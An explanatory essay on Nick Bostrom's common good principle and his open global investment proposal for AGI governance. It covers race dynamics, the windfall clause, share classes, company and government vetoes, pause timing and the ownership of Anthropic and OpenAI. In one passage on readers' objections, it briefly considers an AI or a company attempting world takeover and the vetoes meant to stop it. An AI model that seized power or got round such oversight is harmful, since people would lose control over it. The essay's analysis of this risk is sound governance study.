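# Nick Bostrom's common good principle and open global investment proposal for AGI

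## What is the common good principle, and why did Bostrom propose it?

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford and writes about the long-term consequences of technology. Two of his proposals concern who should own and direct the most powerful forms of artificial intelligence. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he proposed the common good principle, a moral norm that would require such systems to serve all of humanity. In a 2025 working paper, he tentatively outlined open global investment, an arrangement in which companies with shareholders around the world would build the technology under government regulation.

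Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain. Bostrom thinks AGI could quickly lead to superintelligence, because capable machines could take over the work of improving machines. He calls this rapid improvement an intelligence explosion. The control problem is his term for the task of making the resulting system behave as its builders intend.

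Ownership of superintelligence matters more than ownership of most inventions. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) imagine cheap machines replacing almost all human labour, so that income goes to the owners of capital instead of wage earners. They also consider it possible that whoever develops superintelligence first would gain a large enough advantage to decide the future alone. The 2014 principle sets the same standard for a private company, a state or a group of states, without favouring any of them. Bostrom wrote that superintelligence "should be developed only for the benefit of all of humanity and in ..." (p. 254).

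Endnote 47 adds that the well-being of animals and other sentient beings, including digital minds, must also receive due consideration, and that a developer may not substitute its own moral intuitions for those of the wider moral community. Bostrom leaves open whether people could own superintelligent systems and which legal order should follow their arrival. He asks only that the choice of that order serve everybody, not just whoever built the first system.

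### The fear of a race

Bostrom presents the principle at the end of a section on collaboration (pages 246 to 254), and his argument for it starts with race dynamics. A race dynamic exists when one project fears that another will overtake it, even if that fear is mistaken. Bostrom notes on page 246 that the Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close.

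Box 13, on pages 247 and 248, contains a small game-theoretic model of such a race. Several teams compete, and each decides how much to invest in safety, from 0 (a completely unsafe AI) to 1 (a perfectly safe one). A team's performance is its capability, meaning ability and luck, minus a penalty for its precautions. The team with the best performance builds the first AI, and its safety investment determines how dangerous that AI is. In the worst case, all teams are equally capable, so the team that takes the fewest precautions wins. Every team then invests nothing in safety at the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

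Suppose, for example, that two equal teams compete for a prize. The winner receives a fraction of the maximum prize equal to its safety level, and the loser gets nothing. If both teams choose a safety level of 0.8, each wins half the time and so expects 0.4. If one team lowers its safety to 0.7, it is certain to win and receives 0.7. Its rival then drops to 0.6, and the teams keep undercutting each other until their safety levels reach zero.

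Bostrom then varies the conditions. When capability differs more between teams, a small cut in safety is less likely to change who wins, so teams are less tempted to make one. Five teams run more risk than two in every version he plots. Information about who is ahead increases risk on average, because although a leader who knows it leads can be more cautious, close rivals who know they are close take extra risks. Teams take fewer risks when they hold a stake in each other's success, since coming second no longer means losing everything, so Bostrom recommends on page 248 that "we should encourage various forms of cross-investment".

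In the invented example, if each team owns half of the other, both collect half the prize whoever wins. Trimming safety from 0.8 to 0.7 then lowers each team's expected payoff from 0.4 to 0.35, so neither has a reason to cut. If the loser gets only a fifth of the prize, the team that trims still ends up with 0.56 instead of 0.4. So in the worst case, when the teams are perfectly matched, only an equal split removes the incentive to cut safety, although any stake reduces the gain from cutting. The recommendation takes up one sentence of a box, but ownership across company and national lines is central to what Bostrom proposed eleven years later.

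In *Superintelligence 28*, the notes of a 2015 online reading group on the book, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality and useful mainly for exposing assumptions. He questioned whether safety and capability really conflict. Customers may reward careful firms, and AI that works closely with people over long periods may need to be safe to work well. If so, firms would invest in safety out of self-interest. One participant replied that policy should focus on cases where incentives work against safety, since the others don't need intervention.

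The host of the group pointed out that a team that takes no safety precautions wins a world worth nothing, and would often prefer a smaller chance of winning a better one. Many models therefore predict less safety than anyone would want, but not zero. That seems right wherever luck plays a part. The zero result depends on teams being so evenly matched that a slightly more careful one has no chance, and Bostrom's own curves show the danger falling as differences in capability grow. The model is better evidence that rivalry reduces precautions when they slow teams down than it is of how large the reduction would be.

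### Why everybody should get a share

Bostrom argues on page 249 that collaboration would reduce haste, leave more room for safety work, lower the danger of violent conflict and let teams share ideas about control. He also expects it to spread the gains more widely. Sponsors want at least their own fair share, so a project with many sponsors provides for many people. In a larger project, outsiders are more likely to have a friend or relative inside, and the group is more likely to include at least one altruist. Sharing with outsiders also costs members less as membership grows. If 90% of all people already belonged to the project, raising everyone else to the members' level would cost the members no more than 10% of their holdings.

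A further reason is that a broad project would probably work under public oversight, which might stop a clique of programmers or investors from taking everything. Bostrom qualifies this in endnote 37. Oversight by a single government could let one nation monopolise the gains, which he thinks would be worse than having altruists who answer to nobody make sure that everyone benefits. Even the nation's own citizens might get nothing if a political elite or a few agency staff captured the proceeds. The comparison is a little lopsided, since it sets a selfish government against unselfish private actors, and nobody can reliably tell real altruists from people who claim to be altruists. But it does show that Bostrom's main concern in this passage is spreading the benefits. He values public control because it might do that, and he would give it up where it failed to.

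Bostrom's moral case for sharing, on page 250, rests on fairness and does not require valuing equality for its own sake. A project that creates superintelligence endangers everyone on the planet, including people who never agreed to it, so fairness requires at least that everyone share in the upside. Bostrom and colleagues later gave the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but still bears her share of the risk. From this they drew a policy criterion they call universal benefit, which says that everyone who is alive at the transition, or who could be harmed by it, should get some share of the gains as compensation. They do not say how large a share would match the risk.

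Prudence favours the principle partly because a promise to share the benefits of AGI would give people less reason to fight over who develops it first, since everyone would gain from any project's success. Self-interest also favours a deal that guarantees everyone a share, even a tiny one, because the total could be so large. If the observable universe is as empty as it looks, it contains more than one galaxy for every person alive, and Bostrom writes that most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies.

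This argument works only for people whose wants can be satisfied, and Bostrom names the exceptions. A utilitarian who counts happy lives will value a billion galaxies a billion times as much as one. Some people care about rank, and two people who both want to be the richest cannot both be satisfied, however much wealth there is. Money may also buy things in the future that it cannot buy now. A billionaire today does not live a thousand times longer than a millionaire, but a digital mind with a thousand times the computing power could enjoy a thousand times the subjective lifespan. Even so, Bostrom thinks most people would take a certain 2,000 extra years over a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, although the gamble averages 3,000 (p. 251). He grants that the prudential case varies with the person and the situation. That concession may weaken his case, because the people who lead a race to build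 superintelligence could well care about rank more than most.

In a 2018 paper, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of it would pay every person $40,000 a year. In a world that rich, those who gain most from AI would need to share only a little, a condition the paper calls epsilon-magnanimity. The paper also proposes a criterion of continuity, which means keeping enough order for people to trade and insure each other, and not needlessly concentrating or reshuffling wealth.

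Bostrom proposed a norm rather than an organisation because of timing. While nobody knows which project will develop superintelligence first, every competitor has a selfish reason to agree to share the benefits. That reason fades as the projects near success and the leader learns it is ahead. This favoured an early agreement, but in 2014 few governments took superintelligence seriously enough to sign anything, and a formal joint project might have sped up the technology before anyone could control it. A moral norm avoided both problems. Individuals and firms could adopt it voluntarily, it would have time to gain acceptance, and states could later write it into laws and treaties.

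### The windfall clause

Bostrom meant the principle to be compatible with profit. On page 254 he suggests that a firm could satisfy it with a windfall clause, an advance promise to share any profits above a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, evenly among all people. A firm that made $3 trillion in profit in a year would treat the first trillion as usual and owe the other $2 trillion, or about $240 for each person alive. States could make a similar promise about any national economy that exceeded 90% of world output. Bostrom thought adopting the clause would cost a firm almost nothing, because hardly any firm would expect to reach the ceiling. One drawback is that a firm would keep none of its profits above the ceiling. In endnote 48 he considers letting the winner keep a larger share as an incentive.

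O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, turned the suggestion into a legal design. A firm would sign voluntarily, and the promise would then bind it. They replaced the fixed sum with a share of gross world product, the yearly output of the whole world economy, so that the threshold rises as the world gets richer. Profits of about 1% of world product or more count as a windfall. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets:

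| Profit as a share of gross world product | Part of the profit in that band that the firm owes |
|---|---|
| up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world product might be $268 trillion. Under their 2020 version, the firm would owe about $488 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. Bostrom's trillion-dollar ceiling would take $4 trillion, roughly eight times as much. The 2020 version is easier to sign because a firm always keeps part of any extra profit, but it gives humanity far less. For comparison, Apple's 2018 profits were 0.06% of world product, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no firm in history whose profits had reached 1%. They also argue that joining is in companies' own interest because it would win goodwill among customers, make recruitment easier, and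 lower the risk that governments will tax them heavily or seize them.

It is uncertain whether a court would hold a firm to the promise. According to *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, English judges might treat the term that adequate damages could depend on as a disguised penalty and strike it out.

No major AI company signed a windfall clause in the first decade. AABoyles (2020), in *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause*, put the question to forecasters on Metaculus with a deadline of 2025, and it resolved as "No". OpenAI had something close to a windfall clause for a while. When it set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped investors' returns, and its nonprofit parent had a right to everything above the caps, as *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* recounts. The restructuring of October 2025 ended that right. According to Not For Private Gain's *November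 update*, the nonprofit instead holds 26% of the company, up from about 2%, and a warrant of unspecified value. Taylor (2025), writing as chair of OpenAI's board in *Built to benefit everyone*, put the stake at about $130 billion. This is a much better deal for the nonprofit if OpenAI has ordinary success, but it looks worse for the extreme success that Bostrom had in mind, because a claim on nearly all of the largest profits has become a claim on about a quarter, plus whatever the warrant brings.

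Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, took a different approach in October 2026, ahead of its stock-market listing. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval, and a further 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund's stake would grow with the company's value, as a windfall payment would. But the board decides whether to make each addition, the company owns the fund outright, and nobody has yet named the beneficiaries. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, quote the accounting scholar Brian Mittendorf, who sees "more of an intention to do things in the future" than a present act. By then, investors had valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion, presumably for a chance at enormous profits. It is harder to tell them, as Bostrom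 could in 2014, that giving those profits away costs nothing.

### A promise that a leader can break

On page 254, Bostrom calls his own wording vague and says it would eventually need sharpening into specific, verifiable requirements. OpenAI's history shows why. Taylor gives the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, which is nearly the language of the principle. Yet he does so while announcing a restructuring that removed the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps, which the mission's wording did not prevent. "Benefit" could mean a yearly payment, a vote, a cure for a disease or merely cheaper software, and a company can claim to provide at least one of these whatever it does with its profits. Bostrom did not expect much from words alone, but he hoped, on page 259, that people who professed the principle might gradually come to think that way.

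A participant in the reading group doubted even this. In a comment in *Superintelligence 28*, the participant argued that everyone would support the principle before superintelligence exists, but that a party that has gained the lead is unlikely to share with those it regards as competitors or enemies. Bostrom would presumably reply that the parties should agree early, while the winner is unknown. Early agreement explains why a future leader would promise to share, but it doesn't give that leader a reason to keep the promise. The participant saw hope only in a collaboration so closely intertwined from the start that nobody could cheat during development and take everything. Cross-investment is a mild version of that. Shares that outsiders already hold are harder to take back than a statement of good intentions, as long as courts and governments keep enforcing them.

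## How would open global investment work, and who could stop a dangerous system?

Bostrom's later proposal, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), is based on shares that outsiders would actually hold. He posted version 1.0 of the working paper on his website in July 2025. Version 1.11 appeared in August on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated AI risk, and he answered readers' objections there.

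Open global investment (OGI) has five elements. AGI companies encourage people in many countries to buy shares. Governments and companies take steps to reduce the risk of expropriation, in which a government takes a company or its owners' shares, either openly or through taxes and rules that have the same effect. The companies adopt stronger internal governance than usual. They work within a framework for responsible AI set by the host government (the government of the country where a company is based), or in partnership with that government. States add whatever international agreements they want and can reach.

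Bostrom gives three reasons for open global investment. First, property law is old and well tested, so it may hold up better than a scheme invented for AGI. Second, spreading ownership among powerful people at home and abroad would give them a personal reason to defend the company's rights, and would let rival states invest in the leading project instead of resenting it. Third, the model has a realistic chance of adoption if AGI is only a few years away, because existing companies and investors would need to make only fairly small changes.

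Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", or more exactly, something the present market imperfectly resembles. When he wrote, investors anywhere could already buy shares in Alphabet, Meta and most of the large chip makers, and big funds from friendly countries could probably negotiate stakes in private companies such as OpenAI. The paper can therefore serve as a case for opening ownership further, but Bostrom thinks its more important use may be as a case against moves in the other direction, such as nationalisation. That second case is easier to make because it only requires the present arrangement to be better than a state takeover. He says he does not have very high conviction in the model, but wants people to consider it when they compare options.

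### AGI Corp

Bostrom's most detailed example has a single leading company in the United States, which he calls AGI Corp. It is listed on a stock exchange, either as an ordinary corporation or as a Delaware public benefit corporation, a legal form that gives directors more room to put a public mission ahead of profit. Private investors, sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) and foreign governments buy its shares. These governments include rivals of the United States, and each country's stake might be capped at 20%. The board meets more often than usual and has its own resources for internal oversight.

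Ideally, charities whose task is to benefit all of humanity would own a significant part of the company. This part of the example comes closest to the common good principle, but the example includes no mechanism to bring about such ownership. The charities must either hold shares already or buy them at the market price.

The government helps AGI Corp get ahead and stay ahead. It can offer subsidies, tax breaks and regulatory waivers, and it can hold back competitors, for instance by restricting their access to advanced chips. It can also agree not to enforce antitrust law so that AGI Corp can buy its rivals. American leaders pledge not to seize the company, and legal devices make seizure costly.

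A stock-market listing has drawbacks for safety. Disclosure rules could reveal secrets to competitors, and activist investors could push the company towards quick profits. Bostrom wonders how managers would explain on an earnings call that they had given up billions because they saw a 40% chance that their models were conscious. He suggests remedies such as a public benefit charter, a listed fund that owns a large part of a private company, and several classes of shares.

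Share classes can separate profits from control. Bostrom's illustrative figures give 1 vote to a class A share, 10 to class B and 1,000 to class C. Suppose AGI Corp issues 1,000 shares and every share earns the same profit:

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes | Part of the profits | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 1 | 900 | 90% | 7.6% |
| B | 90 | 10 | 900 | 9% | 7.6% |
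| C | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 84.7% |

The owners of six class C shares could outvote everyone else combined. A foreign state that bought 200 class A shares would reach the 20% limit and collect a fifth of the profits but have only 1.7% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but he also suggests selling class B and C shares only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and giving class C shares to founders or other key parties. The United States could offer access to class C shares in return for concessions, such as support for its export controls on chips. A company structured this way would share its profits much more widely than its control.

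Class C holders would decide whether AGI Corp stops. In the invented example, they would bear only 1% of the forgone profits, so they could afford to stop if they cared about safety. If they didn't, the other shareholders could not overrule them.

### One company or several

AGI Corp is the single leading company in the version of the model that Bostrom calls OGI-1. In OGI-N there are several leading companies, and the government does not favour one of them or help it absorb the others.

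If AGI is like other general-purpose technologies, there is a case for having several companies develop it. Competition would bring faster progress and lower prices, and customers would keep some of the gains that a monopolist would take as profit. Investors who feared backing the wrong company could buy shares in all the likely winners. They would then have the same reason as the cross-owned teams in the 2014 model to dislike a race, but the managers who set the pace might still want their own company to win.

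The case for one company starts from the control problem. A developer may need to slow down at a critical level of capability to test more safeguards. If rivals are close behind, slowing down may only let a less careful developer take the lead. Competition also weakens smaller acts of restraint, since a rival can sell the harmful product that one company refuses to make. The United States could limit the field to one company by requiring a licence for advanced AI projects, issuing only one, and pressing other countries to ban competitors.

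Bostrom takes no side, but the choice affects his other arguments. OGI-N is close to the present market, so it is arguably more practical on a short timeline. OGI-1 offers more room for caution, but to create it a government would have to suppress or merge some of the world's most valuable companies, which their owners would see as a major change to the status quo.

### Two vetoes

In either version, the host government keeps its ordinary power to make laws. It can block a product it considers unsafe, halt development of more advanced models until they meet its standards, and vet technical staff to guard against spies. The company can also refuse to build or release a system. In his replies on LessWrong, Bostrom describes these as two veto points, compared with only one in a national project owned and run by a single state.

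A second veto helps most when the two parties judge independently. Suppose the company and the government would each wrongly approve a dangerous system 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both would approve it only 9% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the second veto leaves the figure at 30%.

The company's veto is weaker when there are several companies. If five companies each have a 30% chance of wrongly going ahead, there is about an 83% chance that at least one will. A government that makes one judgement for the whole industry, with the same 30% chance of error, would then let a dangerous system through about 25% of the time, barely better than the 30% with a single gatekeeper. OGI-1 avoids this problem but creates another, because the government has subsidised the firm it polices, removed its rivals and perhaps bought some of its stock. Officials who rely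 on AGI Corp for their country's lead may be reluctant to accept that its newest model is dangerous.

The profit motive can also weaken the company's own judgement. Bostrom expects it to influence the company strongly, but he points out that AGI would affect shareholders in ways beyond dividends, so they may care about more than money. A catastrophe would harm them like everyone else, which gives them some reason for caution. They have less reason than the public, though, because only shareholders would receive the profits.

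Anthropic provides a recent test of corporate restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), warned in September that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. The company then promised, as an experiment, that for 14 days after training each new frontier model it would not use that model for research to make future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. The promise shows that a company can restrain itself without a government order. But two weeks is very little from a firm whose own leader says the whole field is moving too fast, and the obvious explanation is competition.

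### Can the government act in time?

The government veto in Bostrom's proposal is mainly a power to make rules, and he doubts that rules could keep up with an intelligence explosion. Officials need time to draft, review and introduce a regulation, and many decisions would be technical judgements about new situations. He compares them to those of military commanders, who cannot run a campaign from a code of regulations. The faster events move, the more depends on the character and competence of the few people in charge.

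He therefore suggests tying the company more closely to the government. AGI Corp could meet regularly with a task force of technical experts and senior officials, and the president and congressional leaders might attend when the stakes were high. The government could also place its own representatives inside the company or set up a board to monitor it continuously. The furthest step would be a public-private partnership. American defence contractors already work under a similar arrangement. The government has staff in their plants, controls what they may share with foreigners, and can legally force them to put its orders first.

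Close ties would help the government learn of a dangerous system before its release. They would also make the two vetoes less independent, since officials who take part in a company's decisions every week may come to share its hopes and overlook the same problems. Investors might worry too, because a long halt can cost them as much as a special tax. Bostrom accepts that deep government involvement would call for extra safeguards for shareholders.

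In late 2026 the United States was still debating whether to create such powers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The paper's own proposals for American regulation were tentative and based on less than a week's work. In a second essay, Amodei set out principles for future legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them, including required risk assessments, outside testing, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees. The use of such evaluators is close to what Bostrom proposed in 2025. A government that has yet to pass such measures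 has the authority in principle to stop a dangerous system, but it may not find out about the system in time to act.

Bostrom intends the model only for the period before full superintelligence. He finds it very hard to imagine good government for a world that people share with many kinds of digital minds, and he hopes that leaders will by then have superintelligent advisers to help them reform their institutions. The model's task is therefore limited to bringing the world to that point with as little conflict as possible. The company and the government must exercise any veto before the transition, because the model includes no plan for correcting a bad outcome afterwards.

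### Objections from readers

One reader on LessWrong thought the proposal amounted to "let the companies do as they will" under the name of governance. Bostrom replied that the government would regulate the companies, and might become their partner, but would not run an AGI project itself or hand one over to an international body. This distinguishes the proposal from the alternatives, but it is less clear that it differs from the present situation, because the paper does not specify what the safety rules should be.

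Another reader objected that corporations often serve the people who run them. The builders of a superintelligence could make it favour them over their own shareholders, and the pursuit of profit can lead decent employees to act against the public, as it did in the tobacco industry. Bostrom answered that officials and the heads of charities also abuse their positions, so the objection counts against his model only if companies are worse. He suspected that the choice would depend on how far one trusts the particular people likely to lead each kind of project. He added that governments could ban harmful ways of making money and still keep the model. The reader pointed out that strict rules or large public contracts would weaken two advantages Bostrom claims for the model, that it suits the present AI companies and that it needs no massive public funding. Bostrom's answer, that companies would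 still prefer these terms to nationalisation, seems right, but it implies that the safest version of the model is not the easiest to adopt.

The first reader also asked what would happen if an AI, or a company using one, tried to take over the world. Bostrom agreed that the model does not particularly address an AI that acts on its own initiative, and said that every model of governance faces the same problem. He relied on the two vetoes to keep such a system from being built or released. He suggested that the host government closely scrutinize a power-hungry company, and noted that people inside a government laboratory might also attempt a takeover. The danger may still be larger under some models than others, because ownership affects how fast developers move and who can tell them to stop.

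A third reader wanted development to stop entirely. They would not gamble on humanity's survival even at odds of 99 to 1, and argued that nobody may take such a risk for people who have not agreed to it. Bostrom conceded that OGI is the wrong model for anyone who wants a complete halt, since his paper does not address whether AGI should exist. He also said he thinks alignment is more likely than a shutdown, and that the reader's family would probably live longer if AGI arrived. His 2014 argument for sharing the gains also began from the fact that people had not agreed to the risk, but it offered them compensation, while this reader wanted the right to refuse the risk.

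### How long should a pause last?

Bostrom (2026) quantifies the claim about longer lives in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to about 1,400. Launching immediately then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that everyone dies is below 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years. The calculation covers only people who already exist. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations, who would never be born if humanity went extinct, for later work.

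Waiting can still be better than launching at once. In the simple version of Bostrom's model, about one person in forty dies of ordinary causes during each year of delay. Waiting is therefore worthwhile roughly as long as another year of safety work would reduce the risk by more than 2.5 percentage points. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, his formula gives a wait of about nine years. If it removes half each year, the wait falls to about four years, because the work is soon done. If it removes only a hundredth, the formula gives no wait at all, because waiting reduces the risk too little.

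A more detailed version separates the time before AGI exists from a pause between its completion and its general use. Bostrom assumes that safety research would speed up greatly once researchers could study the finished system, then slow again after a year or so. Under that assumption, the best pause often lasts a few months to a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to slow down before deploying it. The advice depends heavily on the assumed burst of progress, which nobody can yet observe.

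Häggström reads the paper as a case for acceleration and finds that position abhorrent. Bostrom says the paper supports no particular policy by itself. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that he and his colleagues think only many years of slowdown could make the risk very small. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so they want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If they are right, the two vetoes are not enough even when both work, because neither an American company nor the American government can veto a Chinese project.

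Bostrom worries that some pauses could backfire. A pause that comes too early could make people unwilling to accept a more useful one later. A ban with an exemption for national security could move the work into secret military programmes, and an international ban could become permanent. He is more favourable to a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. He also sees a place for the United States and China to agree to a short suspension of large training runs, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest data centres are idle.

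At the time of writing, he estimated that the leading company was a few months ahead. A longer pause of the kind he prefers would need a developer with a larger lead, which OGI-1 is meant to create. He doesn't draw that conclusion himself, and in a footnote to the same paper he cautions that a single dominant developer could keep finding reasons to wait and never launch, whereas competitors would probably force a decision.

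## Would open investment spread ownership and benefits more widely than a national project?

Bostrom argues that open investment would be fairer than a national project, first because of how many people a national project would exclude. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people, so a project owned by the US government would leave the other 95.8% with no ownership and no say. Those people also produce 74% of the world's output, or 85% after adjusting for purchasing power. In an open company, anyone with some savings and access to a stock exchange could buy shares. Many others would own a little through a pension fund, an index fund or their country's sovereign wealth fund.

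Even Americans might not control an American project. Bostrom recalls that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt died. AGI could make such secrecy more dangerous, because a small group would need far fewer people to cooperate to seize power if machines could do the work of intelligence analysts, propagandists, police and soldiers.

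Bostrom compares open investment with a national project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everybody holds the same amount, to almost 1, when one person holds everything. The figure for world wealth is about 0.89. No standard database gives one for share ownership, but shares are more concentrated than other wealth, so he estimates 0.90 to 0.92. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares but only about 35% of all wealth. He gets about 0.96 for an American national project in which every citizen has an equal stake and foreigners have none, which makes the national project more unequal than open investment.

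The 0.96 comes from the formula for the Gini coefficient, 1 − 2B, where B is the area under a curve showing how much of the asset the poorest 10%, 20% and so on of the world's people hold. If a fraction p of the people hold a fraction s of the asset, with equal holdings inside each group, the curve is two straight lines. The areas under them are (1 − p)(1 − s)/2 and p(2 − s)/2, which add up to (1 − s + p)/2, so the Gini coefficient is s − p. For the American project, s is 1 and p is 0.042, which gives 0.958.

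### How much does the comparison prove?

Bostrom's figure assumes that a national project would give foreigners nothing. If it divided 10% of its gains equally among them, s would fall to 0.9 and the Gini coefficient to about 0.86, which is lower than his estimate for open investment. Giving away roughly 4% to 6% would make the two models' Gini coefficients equal.

If the project earned $1 trillion in a year and gave a tenth of it to foreigners, each foreigner would receive only about $13, while each American would receive about $2,600. The Gini coefficient would still be lower than under worldwide shareholding, because people who own no shares would get nothing from an open company. Bostrom could fairly answer that no government is obliged to give even this much. The next Congress could also cancel the gift, whereas shareholders have a legal claim to dividends.

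Bostrom's estimate for shares is also less certain than his other numbers. If a fraction h of the world's people own shares, and the Gini coefficient among those owners is g, the coefficient for the whole world is 1 − h(1 − g). Suppose g is 0.8. If two-fifths of all people own shares, directly or through a pension, the result is 0.92, the top of his range. If only a fifth do, it is 0.96, the same as for the American project. Shares in AGI companies may be even more concentrated, because founders, employees and early backers hold large blocks of them.

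Other considerations favour Bostrom. Assuming that all Americans would have equal stakes is generous, as he says, and if only half of them benefited, the national figure would rise to 0.98. Governments would tax an open company's profits and its shareholders' dividends, then spend the money on people who own no shares. Much of that revenue would go to the United States, which limits the benefit to the rest of the world, but other countries could tax their own residents' dividends and capital gains. If several companies competed, part of the profit would turn into lower prices, which benefit customers whether or not they invest. A national project could also charge low prices, though it would be under less pressure to do so.

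The two models are thus close enough on money that the result depends on how much each owner gives away, but they differ on control. The US government could send every person on Earth a cheque and still make every decision itself, so giving money away would not change the 0.96 for influence. An open company can give foreigners some influence if it sells them shares with votes that count. Much of this influence would pass through intermediaries such as fund managers. Three American ones, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together control about 25% of the votes in S&P 500 companies. Bostrom compares them to elected representatives, who also decide on behalf of many others. The comparison is loose, because savers can move their money elsewhere but cannot vote a fund manager out.

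### Who owns Anthropic?

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. No other company whose main business is building frontier AI models had done so before. It priced 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). That was around 5% of the company at the $1.5 trillion valuation given in The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). The banks running the sale then used an option to buy more shares, which brought the total at closing to 1.127 billion, or about 6% of the company (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA, bought another 313 million shares privately at the same price.

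Retail investors reportedly got about 15% of Anthropic's offering, according to 第一财经's *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026), which works out to less than 1% of the company. Outside the United States, the offering covered Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Britain and some countries of the European Economic Area, according to 卜's *复刻SpaceX认购热？*. Together with the United States, these countries have only about an eighth of the world's population. Investors elsewhere could buy shares on Nasdaq once trading began, if their broker allowed it.

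Large investors bought into Anthropic before its public offering. Amazon holds 14.6% and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Both are listed companies, so anyone with a fund that held them already owned a small part of Anthropic indirectly. Their combined stake is more than four times the share of the company sold in the offering. Foreign states are investors too. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, is one of the largest and plans to stay invested, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026).

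The votes are much more concentrated. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes several classes of shares, as Bostrom's example does, but these separate profit from control more sharply. The public buys class A shares, with one vote each. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google hold class N shares, which have the same claim on profits but generally no vote. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single class F share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote and no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, holds a separate class that lets it elect a majority of the board.

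| Holder | Approximate part of the company | Power to elect the seven directors |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 15% | none |
| Google | 13% | none |
| Seven co-founders | 10% | a majority of the vote for three seats |
| Buyers in the public offering | 6% | a minority of the vote for three seats |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | 5% | none |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | 0% | four seats |

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder holds roughly 240 million shares, which is the basis for the founders' 10%. He also quotes the company's warning that ordinary investors' votes will not normally change any result. One of the trust's five seats was vacant at the time of the listing, so eleven people, the founders and the four trustees, choose the whole board of a company worth $1.5 trillion as long as most of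 the founders agree. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Bostrom's model allows for founder shares with extra votes, and he might well prefer trustees with a public mission to investors who want quick profits. But he also argues against a national project partly because it would deny most of the world influence as well as ownership. Someone in Nairobi who buys Anthropic stock today gets a share of the profits, but she has about as little influence over the company as she would have over a US government laboratory.

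Alphabet and Meta have been public for years, although a few people hold controlling stakes in each. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, listed in June 2026. OpenAI announced the same month that it had filed confidentially for a listing but had not decided when to list, and warned that "it may be a while", according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Buying into the leading American developers is getting easier, and so far this has not required a government policy of the kind Bostrom describes.

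### Rewards for the founders

When Bostrom's paper appeared on LessWrong, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, objected that open investment would protect the stakes of AGI companies' founders and early investors and let them sell at a high price. Dai thinks these people have made a catastrophe more likely, so this struck him as unfair and as a bad incentive. He had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because he didn't want to endorse another AI company. Anthropic was worth about 1,500 times as much when it listed, though early investors gained less than that because later share sales diluted them.

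Bostrom replied that these people invested their time and money under the rules at the time, and that society should hesitate to confiscate their gains afterwards. Elsewhere in the economy, pay has little to do with whether someone raises or lowers the risk of extinction. He thought moral praise and blame might be a better response to their actions. Governments could also tax the largest fortunes more heavily, at rates well below 100%. One of his examples is an extra 10% tax on income or capital gains above $1 trillion.

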